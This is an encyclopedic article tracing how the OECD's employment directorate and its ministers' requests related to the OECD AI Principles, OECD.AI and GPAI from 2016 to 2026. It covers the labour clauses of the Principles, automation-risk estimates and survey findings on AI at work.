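# The OECD's labour directorate and its relations with the OECD AI Principles, OECD.AI and the Global Partnership on AI

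## The OECD's labour directorate and what ministers asked of it, 2016 to 2025

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries. It collects comparable statistics, publishes research on economic and social policy, and sets non-binding standards that governments agree to follow. Two of its departments deal with artificial intelligence (AI) and work. The Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs (ELS) studies how AI affects jobs, wages and working conditions. The Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (DSTI) runs the OECD's general work on AI policy, including its AI standard. They serve different committees of governments, and the ministers who set ELS's tasks have mostly not been those who asked for principles on AI.

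### Who does what at the OECD

An OECD directorate consists of economists, statisticians and policy analysts, and a committee of government delegates directs their work. The Council, where every member country has a seat, sits above the committees and can adopt Recommendations. A government that adheres to one makes a political commitment that no court enforces, and the responsible committee periodically checks what governments have done to carry it out.

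For ELS, that committee is the Employment, Labour and Social Affairs Committee (ELSAC). In a brochure on the directorate's programme for 2017-18, the OECD (2017) gave ELS the lead on employment, social policy, international migration and health, with ELSAC overseeing the first three. Senior officials from all member countries meet in ELSAC twice a year, along with observers from partner countries.

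Two researchers from a Korean state institute attended the March 2018 session and described it in a trip report, KIHASA's *OECD고용노동사회위원회 참석* (2018). The staff presented work in progress, and the delegates criticised parts of it. Japan's delegate wanted an explanation of why automation makes jobs disappear. Spain and Norway wanted a study of income redistribution to count benefits in kind as well as cash, and the staff answered that this would require a far more complex model. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), through which the OECD consults unions, and its business counterpart also spoke in these discussions.

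ELSAC can also propose standards, alone or with another committee. In January 2016 ministers welcomed two new Council Recommendations. ELSAC proposed the one on ageing and employment, and the Council told it to monitor progress and report back within five years. The other, on mental health and work, came from ELSAC and the Health Committee together, and the Council made both responsible for following it up.

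The equivalent directorate and committee for AI are DSTI and the Digital Policy Committee. The committee is responsible for the OECD AI Principles, a 2019 Council Recommendation revised in 2023 and 2024. The Recommendation contains five principles for AI systems and five recommendations to governments. OECD.AI, a website and database of AI policies and indicators, opened in February 2020. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate body with its own group on work and merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

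ELSAC meets at ministerial level every few years, in two series, one for employment and labour (2016 and 2022) and one for social policy (2018 and 2025). At each meeting, ministers set out what they want the OECD to study next. Ministers do not draw up these requests alone. KIHASA's researchers noted that at the March 2018 session, the staff asked delegations to comment on the ministers' declaration by 6 April, more than five weeks before the ministers met. A ministerial request is therefore good evidence of what governments would endorse, but much weaker evidence that the idea came from them rather than from ELS.

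### January 2016: digitisation and the future of work

According to the OECD (2016), more than 40 ministers from member and partner countries came to Paris on 14 and 15 January 2016 for a labour ministerial and a Policy Forum on the Future of Work. Their main worry was the aftermath of the financial crisis. Forty million people in the OECD were still unemployed, almost eight million more than before the crisis.

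The ministers' statement, the OECD's *Building More Resilient and Inclusive Labour Markets* (2016), has one paragraph on technology. In that paragraph, number 17, ministers called digitisation "an enormous opportunity for our economies" and then listed areas where it could cause trouble: the organisation of work, employment relationships, social protection, skills, and the effectiveness of labour market policies and institutions. They wanted a whole-of-government response, in close collaboration with the "social partners" (employers' organisations and unions). The statement does not mention AI.

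The ministers commissioned two relevant pieces of work, the first much more firmly than the second. The first was a review of the OECD Jobs Strategy, the organisation's standing advice on labour market policy since 1994. They assigned it to ELS and the Economics Department, named the supervising committees, and scheduled an interim stocktaking for 2017 and adoption for 2018. In the second, the "Future of work" request in Annex 3, they invited ELSAC, with other relevant committees, to assess how digitisation, technological change, new employment relationships and closer international economic links were changing the nature of work, and what this meant for labour market institutions and social protection. They also asked for guidance on how their own policies should adapt. This request had no deadline and was one of five areas of further work, all "subject to sufficient resources being available".

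Unions read the outcome as an instruction to the directorate. Within a week, TUAC (2016) published an assessment saying that ministers had invited ELS to "focus more on the impact of digitisation and technological change". TUAC's delegates had asked for something broader, an Action Plan for Decent Work in the Digital Economy that the OECD would work on across its directorates. They believed that insecurity in platform work came from a "warped business model", not from technology. The ministers did not include such a plan in their text and asked only for committees to collaborate.

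A Future of Work initiative followed. The OECD brochure describes it as running through 2017 and 2018, covering population ageing, technological change and globalisation, and leading through workshops and policy briefs to a special edition of the annual *Employment Outlook* in 2019. ELS also planned to feed the results into Going Digital, an organisation-wide project on the digital transformation. The OECD traced the Jobs Strategy review directly to the ministers' call of January 2016 in the same brochure, but made no such link for the Future of Work initiative. The initiative's name, subject and timing fit the ministers' request closely, so the request probably authorised it. It is less clear whether the idea came from the request, since the OECD had already held a forum under the same title the day before ministers met.

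The early estimates covered automation in general. In the brochure, the OECD estimated that 9% of jobs in OECD countries were at high risk, meaning that at least 70% of their tasks could be automated, and expected another 25% to change significantly. By the 2019 *Employment Outlook*, it had raised these figures to 14% and 32%.

The OECD was already handling digital policy separately from labour policy. Its document for the 2017 Council listed the 2016 ministerial meetings on the future of work and on the digital economy as two different events. In 2017, ministers took up the subject of ELS's research at the higher level of the Council, where they called on the OECD to analyse how globalisation and technological change affect inequality and the functioning of labour markets.

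### May 2018: social protection in Montréal

The social policy ministers met in Montréal on 15 May 2018, after a day-long public forum. Their concern about technology was who would be left without insurance. Ahead of the meeting, the OECD (2018) argued that globalisation, digitalisation and demographic change were reshaping work, and that for many workers "the traditional link between employment and social protection is weakening". In many countries, entitlement to unemployment benefit, sick pay or a full pension depends on having a regular employer who pays contributions. If more people work through platforms or on short contracts, a system can cover fewer people even if its rules stay the same. Modernising social protection for workers in non-standard jobs was therefore first on the OECD's list of topics for ministers.

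Ministers endorsed a policy statement at the end of the meeting. Employment and Social Development Canada, the host department, said in its release *Canada and OECD reaffirm that everyone should contribute and benefit from growth* (2018) that the statement set a direction for social policy that starts from people's needs, in line with the UN's 2030 goals on poverty and inequality. The programme that ELSAC delegates had seen in March contained a forum session on apps as a new tool of social policy and ministerial sessions on ageing, disadvantage among children and young people, and gender, none of which had AI in its title.

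The OECD's Risks That Matter survey, which asks people which social and economic risks worry them, was under way before the Montréal meeting. Nineteen countries had signed up by March 2018, and the OECD released the first results during the meeting. In 2025 the chairs of a later ministerial described the survey as an outcome of Montréal. That cannot be true of the first round, though the meeting may have secured the survey's future.

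Two weeks later, on 30 and 31 May, the OECD's Council met at ministerial level in Paris. Its members could not agree on a joint text, so the French chair issued one recording a "consensus minus one", the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of MCM 2018* (2018). The separation between labour and AI is easiest to see in this document. Under the heading of inclusive growth, ministers welcomed the new Jobs Strategy, the Montréal outcomes and the future work that the social policy ministers had "invited the OECD to consider carrying out". Under the digital economy, they urged the OECD to pursue discussions on possible principles for "the development and ethical application of artificial intelligence in the service of people", but did not connect this to the labour work. Those discussions produced the AI Principles the following year.

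### June 2022: "ethical artificial intelligence" at the workplace

Labour ministers next met on 7 June 2022, for the first time since 2016, according to the UK Government's *Mission for fairer, greener jobs market agreed at UK-led International Employment summit* (2022). The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine took up much of the day. The agenda called for the chair, Thérèse Coffey of the United Kingdom, to invite ministers to adopt a policy statement, and ministers from all 38 countries adopted it. The statement therefore has more standing than a chair's summary, but it is a political declaration, not a Council Recommendation.

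Ministers now mentioned AI by name. In paragraph 16 of the OECD's *Moving beyond the COVID-19 crisis to a better labour market* (2022), they promised to work with social partners and civil society to support the wide and responsible use at work of "ethical artificial intelligence" and of digital technologies that are "human-centred and accessible". They also insisted on preserving labour rights and standards, including those on health and safety, and on managing risks to job quality, work-life balance and well-being. In paragraph 14, on the state's own use of technology, they promised "greater and responsible use of digital tools" in employment services to process claims, profile jobseekers, match them to vacancies and identify training needs.

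The research request is item 6b of Annex A, "Working better with new technologies". Ministers wanted ELSAC to monitor and analyse labour market issues arising from AI and other technologies, including effects on job quality, fairness, inclusion, accessibility and working conditions, as well as potential bias. They also asked for guidance on adapting occupational health and safety standards as technology evolves. These questions are more specific than those from 2016. For instance, a hiring or scheduling system can be biased against people whose jobs are in no danger of automation.

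Item 6b, however, is a weak request. The annex separates work ELSAC should "continue", such as monitoring the recovery and improving skills policy, from work it should "consider developing" if it has the resources. AI is in the second group, with the low-carbon transition and teleworking.

In paragraph A.4, labour ministers then asked "relevant OECD bodies to collaborate closely" and named eight of them, including their own committee, ELSAC, and the directorate in charge of AI policy, DSTI. The request matters because it explicitly calls on these two bodies to work together, but it should not be given too much weight. It covers the entire work programme, from gender gaps to the green transition, and the environment and education directorates are on the same list. Ministers attached no joint project to it and did not name the Digital Policy Committee, which governs the AI Principles.

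### February 2025: AI for delivering benefits

When social policy ministers met in Paris on 14 February 2025, their discussion of AI was mostly about how it could help the offices that pay benefits, whereas the 2022 request had been about its effects on workers.

Many people who qualify for a social programme never claim it, because the rules are confusing, the forms are a nuisance or claiming carries a stigma. Paragraph 11 of the OECD's *New Frontiers for Social Policy* (2025) presents linked administrative data and digital technologies, including AI, as ways to lower those barriers. A ministry that already holds someone's tax and household records could, in principle, identify an entitlement without waiting for an application. The paragraph sets conditions of fairness, explainability, accountability, privacy protection and guaranteed access for all users. Paragraph 12 repeats most of these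 conditions and adds a reference to people who are "technologically marginalised". It describes the benefits cautiously, as expected from digital technologies "including potentially AI" if governments design and implement them well. In paragraph 13, ministers stress the value of OECD work on programme delivery and of learning from one another about using and procuring AI in social protection. They also briefly call for measures to support workers through the digital and green transitions.

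This text has a lower status than the one from 2022. It is a chairs' statement in which Portugal and Spain reported what ministers had "considered", "noted" or "highlighted", and it has no annex of commissioned work. ELS could fairly cite it as a sign that governments valued a line of research, but not as an instruction to start one.

### The resemblance to the AI Principles

The list in the 2025 statement nearly matches some headings in the AI Principles, which since the 2024 revision have included fairness and privacy, transparency and explainability, and accountability. The match in the 2022 text is looser and is based on the words "human-centred" and "ethical". Neither text cites the Principles.

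The drafters left out the AI Principles but named other OECD instruments. In 2022 ministers referred to the Jobs Strategy, the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and a forthcoming Recommendation on young people, and the 2025 chairs named a draft Recommendation on child well-being. The Principles, already three years old in 2022, would have fitted easily into paragraph 16. Their absence suggests that the drafters did not treat them as a working instrument of labour policy. The drafters probably knew of the Principles, since most of the governments in the room had adopted them through the Council.

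The shared wording also doesn't prove that ministers borrowed from the Principles. Ministers at the Council were already talking about the "ethical application" of AI in May 2018, a year before the Principles existed. The International Labour Organization, which took part in the 2022 meeting, had built its own 2019 declaration on the future of work around a human-centred approach. The 2025 list is more likely to have been borrowed, because explainability is a term from AI policy that social ministries had little reason to coin for themselves. But only the drafting record could show whether the term came from the Principles, from national or European rules that use the same vocabulary, or from a delegate who had worked on either.

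ELSAC does not appear to have held or announced another ministerial meeting by December 2026. The ministerial meeting that the OECD (2026) reported in June of that year was a Council meeting, which welcomed a new Recommendation on quantum technologies. The employment ministers' last two meetings were six years apart, and the same interval would put the next one in 2028.

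## Work and workers in the OECD AI Principles, from the 2018 expert group to the 2024 revision

Labour ministers never cited the AI Principles in their statements, but the preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists their January 2016 statement, in which they requested research on the future of work, among the documents the Council took into account. This is the firmest formal link between ELSAC's side of the OECD and the original Principles. It is weak evidence of influence, because a preamble creates no commitments and the 2016 statement did not mention AI.

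The OECD text of November 2023 still contained the citation. In May 2024 the Council replaced the whole list with a line about OECD standards on privacy, digital security, consumer protection and responsible business conduct. This also removed references to declarations on the digital economy and on small firms, so the drafters were probably just shortening the preamble.

### From expert group to Council

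In May 2018 the Digital Policy Committee, called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024, agreed to form an informal expert group to work out what a set of AI principles should cover. The group was known as AIGO, an acronym the OECD reused in 2022 for its Working Party on AI Governance, a body of government delegates. The experts met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019.

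Delegates to the Digital Policy Committee, rather than the experts, drafted the Recommendation. They worked from the expert group's final document, "with the consultation of other relevant OECD bodies", and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. When the OECD published the group's paper, it highlighted the definition of an AI system and the description of a system's life cycle, and said only that the work had "informed" the draft. The labour clauses could therefore have come from the experts, the committee's delegates or someone they consulted.

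ELSAC is an obvious candidate for one of the "relevant bodies", since one of the five recommendations to governments is about the labour market, but the OECD does not name those bodies in its official history. Consultation might have meant that ELS rewrote a paragraph, or that the committee circulated a text and nobody in ELSAC commented. There was little time for consultation, at least after the experts had finished, because the committee gave its approval no more than six weeks after the Dubai meeting.

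### Who spoke for labour

Of the 55 members on the OECD's published list, three came from a labour ministry or a union. Michael Schönstein headed strategic futures and analysis in the Policy Lab "Digital Work & Society" at Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. Anna Byhovskaya represented TUAC, and Christina Colclough came from UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. Kelly Ross of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, was a contributor but not a member. Business had four members through its own advisory committee, including people from IBM and Microsoft.

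Most governments sent officials who worked on the economy, science or digital policy to the expert group. But Germany's member came from the labour ministry, and the economy ministry's AI adviser was among the contributors. The labour ministry later supported AI-WIPS, the OECD's research programme on AI and work.

No OECD staff appear on the list, not even DSTI's, so it can't show whether ELS helped the group.

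The unions' aims are better documented. After the first meeting, TUAC complained in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that many proposals on AI's social effects "start and end with education and training" and leave out collective bargaining and funds for workers in transition. It wanted a right to an explanation, human command over machines, funded strategies to help workers keep or change their jobs, a union role in running training, and attention to health and safety.

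### The evidence ELS had at the time

The 2019 *Employment Outlook* reported that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation and 32% faced substantial change. Both figures came from a 2018 ELS study. The OECD's Secretary-General quoted them in a speech on 29 May 2018, the month the Digital Policy Committee agreed to form the expert group (Gurría (2018), in *OECD Forum 2018*). He also asked whether retraining would be feasible in every sector.

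The estimate was a response to a much more alarming one. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk, using experts' judgements about whole occupations. The difficulty, as Hyee explained in a later OECD account, is that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines handle some of them badly, such as complex social negotiation and physical manipulation. Two people with the same job title may also do quite different tasks.

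Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* therefore estimated the risk job by job. The researchers kept the experts' 2013 assessments as a baseline but combined them with the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report what they do at work. The Canadian part of the survey classifies occupations finely enough to match them with the experts' assessments (Quintini, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, presentation for ELS, 2019). The researchers used this match to estimate how the risk varied with the hard-to-automate tasks in a job, then applied the result to individual jobs across the survey's countries. The OECD counted a job as high-risk if its estimated likelihood of automation was at least 70%, and as facing significant change if it was between 50% and 70%. The survey data dated from 2012 or 2015.

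These numbers are now outdated because they rest on what experts in 2013 thought machines could do, long before language models could write a usable report or computer program. Even in 2018 they were not a forecast of unemployment, because a job that is technically easy to automate can survive if the machine costs too much, and the method did not count new jobs. When Hyee looked back, automation did not yet seem to have caused net job losses.

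It is unclear whether the figures shaped the Principles. The provision on support for displaced workers fits the 14% figure, and the one on training throughout working life fits the 32% figure. But TUAC was asking for much the same things in September 2018, and the Recommendation contains no statistics and does not refer to the study.

There is better evidence that ELS research reached the digital policy staff at about this time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a 2019 book that DSTI staff prepared for the Digital Policy Committee, Perset, Nishigata and Aranda thanked Stijn Broecke for input and listed ELSAC's work among their sources. Broecke later led ELS's future-of-work team (OECD, 2023). The references for the book's policy chapter include Nedelkoska and Quintini's study, a paper by Byhovskaya and UNI's principles on workers' data. They also include the adopted Recommendation,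 so the book was finished after the Principles were adopted. ELS clearly contributed to the book, which makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that it also contributed to Principle 2.4.

### The labour clauses

The Recommendation's five principles are for "AI actors", which include any organisation that deploys or operates an AI system. An employer that screens applicants with AI software is therefore an AI actor, even if it bought the software from someone else.

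Principle 2.4 is for governments and has three paragraphs:

- Paragraph (a) concerns preparation. Governments should work with stakeholders to get ready for changes in work and society, and should equip people with the skills to use AI.
- Paragraph (b) concerns people whose jobs change or disappear. Governments should take steps towards a "fair transition", including through social dialogue, meaning negotiation and consultation with employers and workers' representatives. The examples are training over a whole working life, support after displacement, and access to new opportunities.
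- Paragraph (c) concerns AI at work. Governments should promote its responsible use, with the aim of safer workers, better jobs, more entrepreneurship and higher productivity, and should try to see that the benefits are widely shared.

Paragraph (c) goes furthest beyond the automation estimates because it covers people who keep their jobs but work under new conditions. It is so general that a government could satisfy it with either a guidance leaflet or a statute. This is one reason the Fair Work project, working through GPAI, later rewrote the Principles for workplaces.

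Employers' own responsibilities are in the first half of the Recommendation. Under Principle 1.2, AI actors should respect "internationally recognised labour rights". Based on the standards of the International Labour Organization (ILO), these are usually read to include freedom of association and collective bargaining, so the Recommendation implicitly covers the bargaining that TUAC wanted but does not name it. Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should make people aware that they are interacting with an AI system, "including in the workplace". The principle's clauses on explaining and challenging a decision apply to everyone and do not mention work.

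Much of TUAC's 2018 list has some counterpart in the text. Its demand for human command resembles the "capacity for human determination" in Principle 1.2, and its transition strategies resemble paragraph (b). The text omits the funding and any union role in running training. The two union representatives in the expert group probably influenced the text, but other members wanted explainable and human-controlled AI for their own reasons.

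The Council changed some of this wording in 2024. The November 2023 revision had changed only the definition of an AI system.

| Provision | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, labour rights | AI actors should respect internationally recognised labour rights | No change |
| 1.3, awareness | People should know when they interact with AI, including at work | No change |
| 1.3, explanation and challenge | People adversely affected should be able to challenge an outcome, using plain information on the factors and logic behind it | Plain information for everyone affected, "where feasible and useful"; people adversely affected should also get information that lets them challenge the output |
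| Risk management | In 1.4, with privacy, digital security, safety and bias as examples of risks | In 1.5, with human rights, labour rights and intellectual property rights among the risks |
| 2.4(a), preparation and skills | Work with stakeholders and equip people with skills | No change |
| 2.4(b), displaced workers | Support, with no method specified | Support "including through social protection" |
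| 2.4(c), responsible use at work | Safety of workers and quality of jobs | Adds the quality of public services |

The new risk list probably matters most for employers. In 2019 they were already supposed to respect labour rights, but as a general value. Since 2024 the Council has recommended that AI actors manage risks to those rights at each phase of a system's life cycle, according to their role. For example, before a company uses software to analyse staff messages, it should now consider whether the software could expose employees who are trying to organise a union.

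Under the revised Principle 1.3, more people should receive a plain explanation, including workers whom a decision affects but does not harm. But an employer can now answer that an explanation is not feasible or not useful, which the 2019 text did not explicitly allow.

The OECD's summary of the main 2024 updates lists disinformation, misuse, safety and environmental sustainability, but none of the labour additions. The 2024 text was still current in 2026.

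### What the 2024 review took from ELS

The Council had told the Digital Policy Committee to report on the Recommendation within five years, in consultation with other relevant committees. The committee's report, OECD (2024), went to the ministerial Council meeting of 2 and 3 May 2024. Its pages on Principle 2.4 draw openly on ELS research.

Most of that research came from the 2023 *Employment Outlook*, the ELS flagship publication, which was devoted to AI that year. The committee cited its findings that AI had so far affected the quality of jobs more than their number, that generative AI could improve the performance of less skilled workers, and that many countries already had laws on discrimination, safety and privacy that covered AI at work. It also cited a 2022 ELS paper by Lassébie and Quintini, who had found that lower-skilled occupations were the most exposed to automation, but immediately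 added that generative AI had put such assumptions in doubt. The committee did not mention the 14% estimate, and its figures on generative AI came from outside the OECD, from a 2023 paper by Zarifhonarvar, who estimated that 32.8% of jobs could be fully affected and 30.7% not at all.

Governments had reported more than 200 initiatives under Principle 2.4, but many of the training programmes were for people who would build AI systems. The committee wanted more training for workers who would use AI, especially the low-skilled. Few governments were monitoring AI's effects on their labour markets, a gap the committee discussed with reference to AI-WIPS. It concluded that there was progress, but that governments needed to do more on monitoring the number, quality and inclusiveness of jobs and on "implementing labour market specific regulation" to promote trustworthy AI at work. The call for regulation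 goes further than Principle 2.4, which does not mention regulation.

AI-WIPS is the only entry for Principle 2.4 in a table of OECD projects that help governments carry out the five recommendations. The committee responsible for the Principles named ELS and the education directorate as partners in the project, so by 2024 it officially counted ELS research as part of putting the Principles into practice. No comparable record survives from the drafting in 2018 and 2019.

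Whether ELS also caused the changes to the text is less clear. The committee recommended adding social protection and public services to Principle 2.4 at the end of its discussion, without having argued for either. It cited the rise of generative AI as the reason for adding intellectual property to the list of risks, but gave no reason for adding labour rights in the same sentence. Social protection is ELSAC's field, and the committee had a duty to consult other committees, so ELSAC had a chance to propose the phrase and may well have done so. A national delegation or TUAC could also have proposed it. The committee's next report is due by May 2029, again after consultation with other committees.

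### The unions' view, from welcome to disappointment

Unions liked the Principles in 2019. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”* welcomed their references to a fair transition and social dialogue, and their recognition of unions as a stakeholder. Colclough, who had sat in the expert group, said in UNI Global Union's statement that unions must now use the text to hold governments accountable.

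TUAC also listed issues that still needed attention: algorithms that set prices and so affect pay on online platforms, liability when machines harm workers' health, data collected through monitoring, and bias in personnel decisions. It wanted workers to negotiate over a technology's goals from the beginning, which goes well beyond telling them that the technology is there.

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means the process by which a company looks for and deals with harm it might cause or contribute to. The OECD said it wanted to give companies practical help in applying the AI Principles and its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, and to support innovation and growth by helping them address harm early. The process has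 six steps, from adopting a policy to providing a remedy. The OECD gives practical examples for each step and states that they are not a complete checklist.

TUAC had supported the project and commented on the text, and the foreword to the guidance, OECD (2026), credits its feedback. But TUAC sharply criticised the result in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. It objected that the guidance makes no reference to the risks of AI in the workplace and does not stress compliance with the ILO's declaration on fundamental rights at work. It also said that the guidance does not acknowledge collective bargaining as a way to regulate AI, and reduces the involvement of workers and others to information and consultation. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch was also disappointed that the OECD had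 not identified the risks of AI, though it still found the guidance useful.

One argument for the OECD's approach is that a method that does not depend on a list of risks will not go out of date when the technology changes. A company that follows the steps properly should also find the harm it does to its own staff, but it may not recognise constant monitoring as harm if it thinks of monitoring as ordinary management. TUAC's complaint is also hard to dismiss because the Council had added labour rights to the risks in Principle 1.5 less than two years earlier, and ELS had already published a book-length report on AI at work that the OECD could have used for examples.

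## Labour research and the OECD.AI Policy Observatory since 2020

DSTI runs OECD.AI, which has a policy database, indicators and a page explaining the purpose of each of the Recommendation's ten parts. ELS research reaches the site mainly through citations and a research programme called AI-WIPS.

### How ELS research reaches OECD.AI

The OECD's web page on Principle 2.4, *Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transition*, gives the 2024 text followed by a three-paragraph rationale that goes further than the Principle. The Council mentioned social dialogue in the Principle but not collective bargaining. In the rationale, the OECD says that countries may have to adapt labour standards and workplace agreements, and can do so through "a combination of regulation, social dialogue and collective bargaining". It also tells policy makers to consider taxation, public employment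 services and how to pay for transitions. Unions had asked for bargaining and funding in 2018, so they got more of what they wanted in the rationale than in the Principle, but the rationale is not part of the standard to which governments adhered.

The page's only footnote, attached to the words "collective bargaining", cites the 2019 *Employment Outlook*. The footnote documents the use of ELS research to interpret the Principles, but it is out of date. The OECD updated the text of the Principle after the 2024 revision but did not add a citation to ELS's 2023 *Employment Outlook*, which covers AI at length.

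AI-WIPS, the programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills, has its own pages on OECD.AI. It was under way by 2021, when ELS published the working paper *Artificial intelligence and employment*. The paper took an American measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI, extended it to 23 OECD countries, and found no clear overall relationship between exposure and employment growth. The acknowledgements show how closely the directorates worked together on it, naming Lea Samek of DSTI alongside ELS colleagues and thanking participants in an OECD expert meeting on AI indicators in February 2021.

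The acknowledgements also show an institutional link to the Policy Lab, the think tank of Germany's labour ministry, where Michael Schönstein of the 2018 expert group worked. This link is not evidence that the ministry influenced the researchers' findings.

### The Principles as a way to sort problems

ELS also used the Principles to organise its own analysis. In their 2022 working paper on the ethical risks of AI in the workplace, Salvi del Pero, Wyckoff and Vourc'h grouped the risks under headings that follow the Principles. Automated hiring shows why this is useful. Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants:

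- **Fairness.** If the software learned from the company's past hiring, and the company used to prefer men, it may rank women lower. Deleting each applicant's sex does not necessarily solve this, because other details, such as a career break, can stand in for it.
- **Transparency.** Applicants may not know that software ranked them, and the recruiter may be unable to explain a low score. An applicant who does not know the reason can hardly challenge it.
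- **Safety and robustness.** Software that works well in the seller's tests may fail with real applicants, for example by misreading a recorded interview with someone who has an unfamiliar accent. If many employers use the same product, the same person may be rejected everywhere.
- **Accountability.** The employer can blame the seller for the software, and the seller can blame the employer for how it was used. The applicant needs to know which of them has to answer.

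Each heading calls for a different remedy: checks for bias, notice to applicants, testing in real conditions and clear legal responsibility. The framework is less helpful in deciding whether the company should have bought the software. TUAC wanted workers to negotiate over that decision from the beginning, but an employer could apply all four remedies without consulting them.

In the 2023 *Employment Outlook*, ELS used the Principles to define trustworthy AI at work and to classify countries' policies. This makes old laws easier to compare with new ones, since a ban on discrimination in hiring counts as a policy on fairness even if it predates the use of AI to rank applicants by decades. ELS has kept the approach for its country reviews. In its review of Japan, the OECD says the series assesses each country's policies and institutions "against the backdrop of the OECD AI Principles".

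By September 2025, the Principles' vocabulary had become routine. In slides on AI and work, the OECD advised governments to promote transparency, explainability and accountability, alongside recommendations on training and social dialogue. This wording alone would be weak evidence of the Principles' influence, but the country reviews name them as their framework.

### The 2022 surveys and the 2023 *Employment Outlook*

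The Principles gave ELS a list of possible harms, but little evidence of how often they occurred. To find out, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 workers and more than 2,000 employers in early 2022, covering manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Among workers who used AI, 79% in finance and 80% in manufacturing said that it had improved their performance. About three in five said they enjoyed their work more. Employers thought that older and low-skilled workers were at greater risk from AI, and that people with disabilities could benefit most, according to the OECD's *AI and work*.

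Workers were much less happy about data collection. Among those who reported that their employer collected data in connection with AI, most had worries, and finance workers had more of them:

| Concern | Finance | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| More pressure to perform | 62% | 56% |
| Privacy | 62% | 51% |
| Too much data collected | 58% | 54% |
| Biased decisions against them | 58% | 51% |

These answers are compatible with the positive findings on performance, because a tool can help people do their jobs and also let managers monitor them.

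Workers whose employers had consulted them about AI reported better outcomes than those who had not been consulted, and training showed the same pattern. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, the 2023 working paper on the surveys, describes both as associations. In the 2025 slides, the OECD said more simply that workers' outcomes "are better when they are consulted". The finding supports the emphasis on social dialogue in Principle 2.4, but it does not establish how much consultation itself improves a job, because an employer that consults its staff may also treat them better in other ways.

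The 2023 *Employment Outlook* drew on the surveys. In its chapter *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, ELS called the net effect of AI on employment ambiguous in theory, because AI can replace people in some tasks but can also make a firm productive enough to need more staff. ELS warned that its evidence did not account for then-recent advances in generative AI, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

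TUAC (2023) responded on 11 July. The unions called the *Outlook*'s account of AI's early impact "nuanced" and pointed to its "sharp divisions on the benefits and risks". They also noted that the OECD had not yet found a sizeable effect on employment or wages, which they attributed to AI adoption being at an early stage.

A year later, the OECD's *Using AI in the workplace* estimated that the occupations at highest risk of automation made up about 27% of employment once AI was taken into account. This figure is not directly comparable with the 14% that ELS had published in 2019, because the older estimate counted individual jobs and the newer one counted whole occupations. The policy paper also covered the main risks of using AI at work and the gaps in policy on them.

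### Software that manages people

Algorithmic management means using software to do all or part of a manager's traditional work, such as assigning tasks or monitoring staff. ELS studied it in a separate employer survey, published in 2025, which asked managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool.

According to the OECD, 90% of managers in the United States said that their firm provided at least one tool. The share ranged from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, with Germany and Spain in between, and was lower in Japan. The differences were larger for heavy use. Among American managers, 76% reported ten or more tools, while European firms most often had three to five. The most common answer in Japan was a single tool, at 29% of firms.

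The OECD's definition includes tools without any AI, such as simple scheduling programs, so the 90% figure does not measure AI use. The distinction may matter little to a worker, since a crude program can also set an unfair shift, but the Principles apply only to AI systems. A government that relied on them alone could leave out some of the software that manages people. The OECD called for an urgent look at policy gaps.

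### The 2026 surveys

ELS repeated its AI surveys in 2026 on a much larger scale, with more than 22,000 workers and more than 8,000 employers. The OECD lists 13 countries on its survey page: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Belgium and Poland, the survey covered workers but not employers. The OECD counts 14 countries in its brief on the results, published on 1 December 2026.

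The new results are hard to compare with those from 2022. ELS changed the questionnaires and added sectors, and only five of the listed countries were in the first round. Canada and France, which took part in 2022, are not on the list.

The main conclusion of the OECD brief *The employment impact of AI* is that the surveys "do not point to widespread AI-driven job displacement today". Few firms said AI had played a major role in cutting staff, but it appeared to pose a larger risk to early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers. Many workers still worried about their jobs, though most employers did not expect AI to reduce headcount soon.

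The Russian newspaper Kommersant published percentages the same day and described them as preliminary results. The figures below come from its article *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* ("AI rarely leads to layoffs", 2026).

| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employers using AI | Increased staff over the past year | 39% |
| Employers using AI | Cut staff over the past year | 11% |
| Other employers | Cut staff over the past year | 12% |
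| Employers using AI | Expect no effect of AI on headcount in the next year | 71% |
| Employers that linked cuts to AI | Early-career staff suffered more than experienced staff | 47% |
| Employers that cut staff because of AI | Froze hiring | 38% |
| Employers that cut staff because of AI | Dismissed staff | 28% |
| Employers that cut staff because of AI | Did both | 31% |
| Workers | Knew of AI-related cuts at their employer | 8% |
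| Workers | Seriously feared losing their job to AI in the next year | 16% |

AI could harm young people without causing many layoffs, because a company that freezes hiring keeps its experienced staff but doesn't take on people looking for a first job. Among employers that cut staff because of AI, 69% had stopped hiring to some extent and 59% had dismissed people, with firms that did both counted in each figure.

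The 47% figure needs more caution because it comes from a small group. Even if all 8,000 employers had used AI, 11% of them would be about 880 firms, and only some of those blamed AI for the cuts. The figure describes cases where AI led to job cuts, so it does not show how much AI has contributed to youth unemployment.

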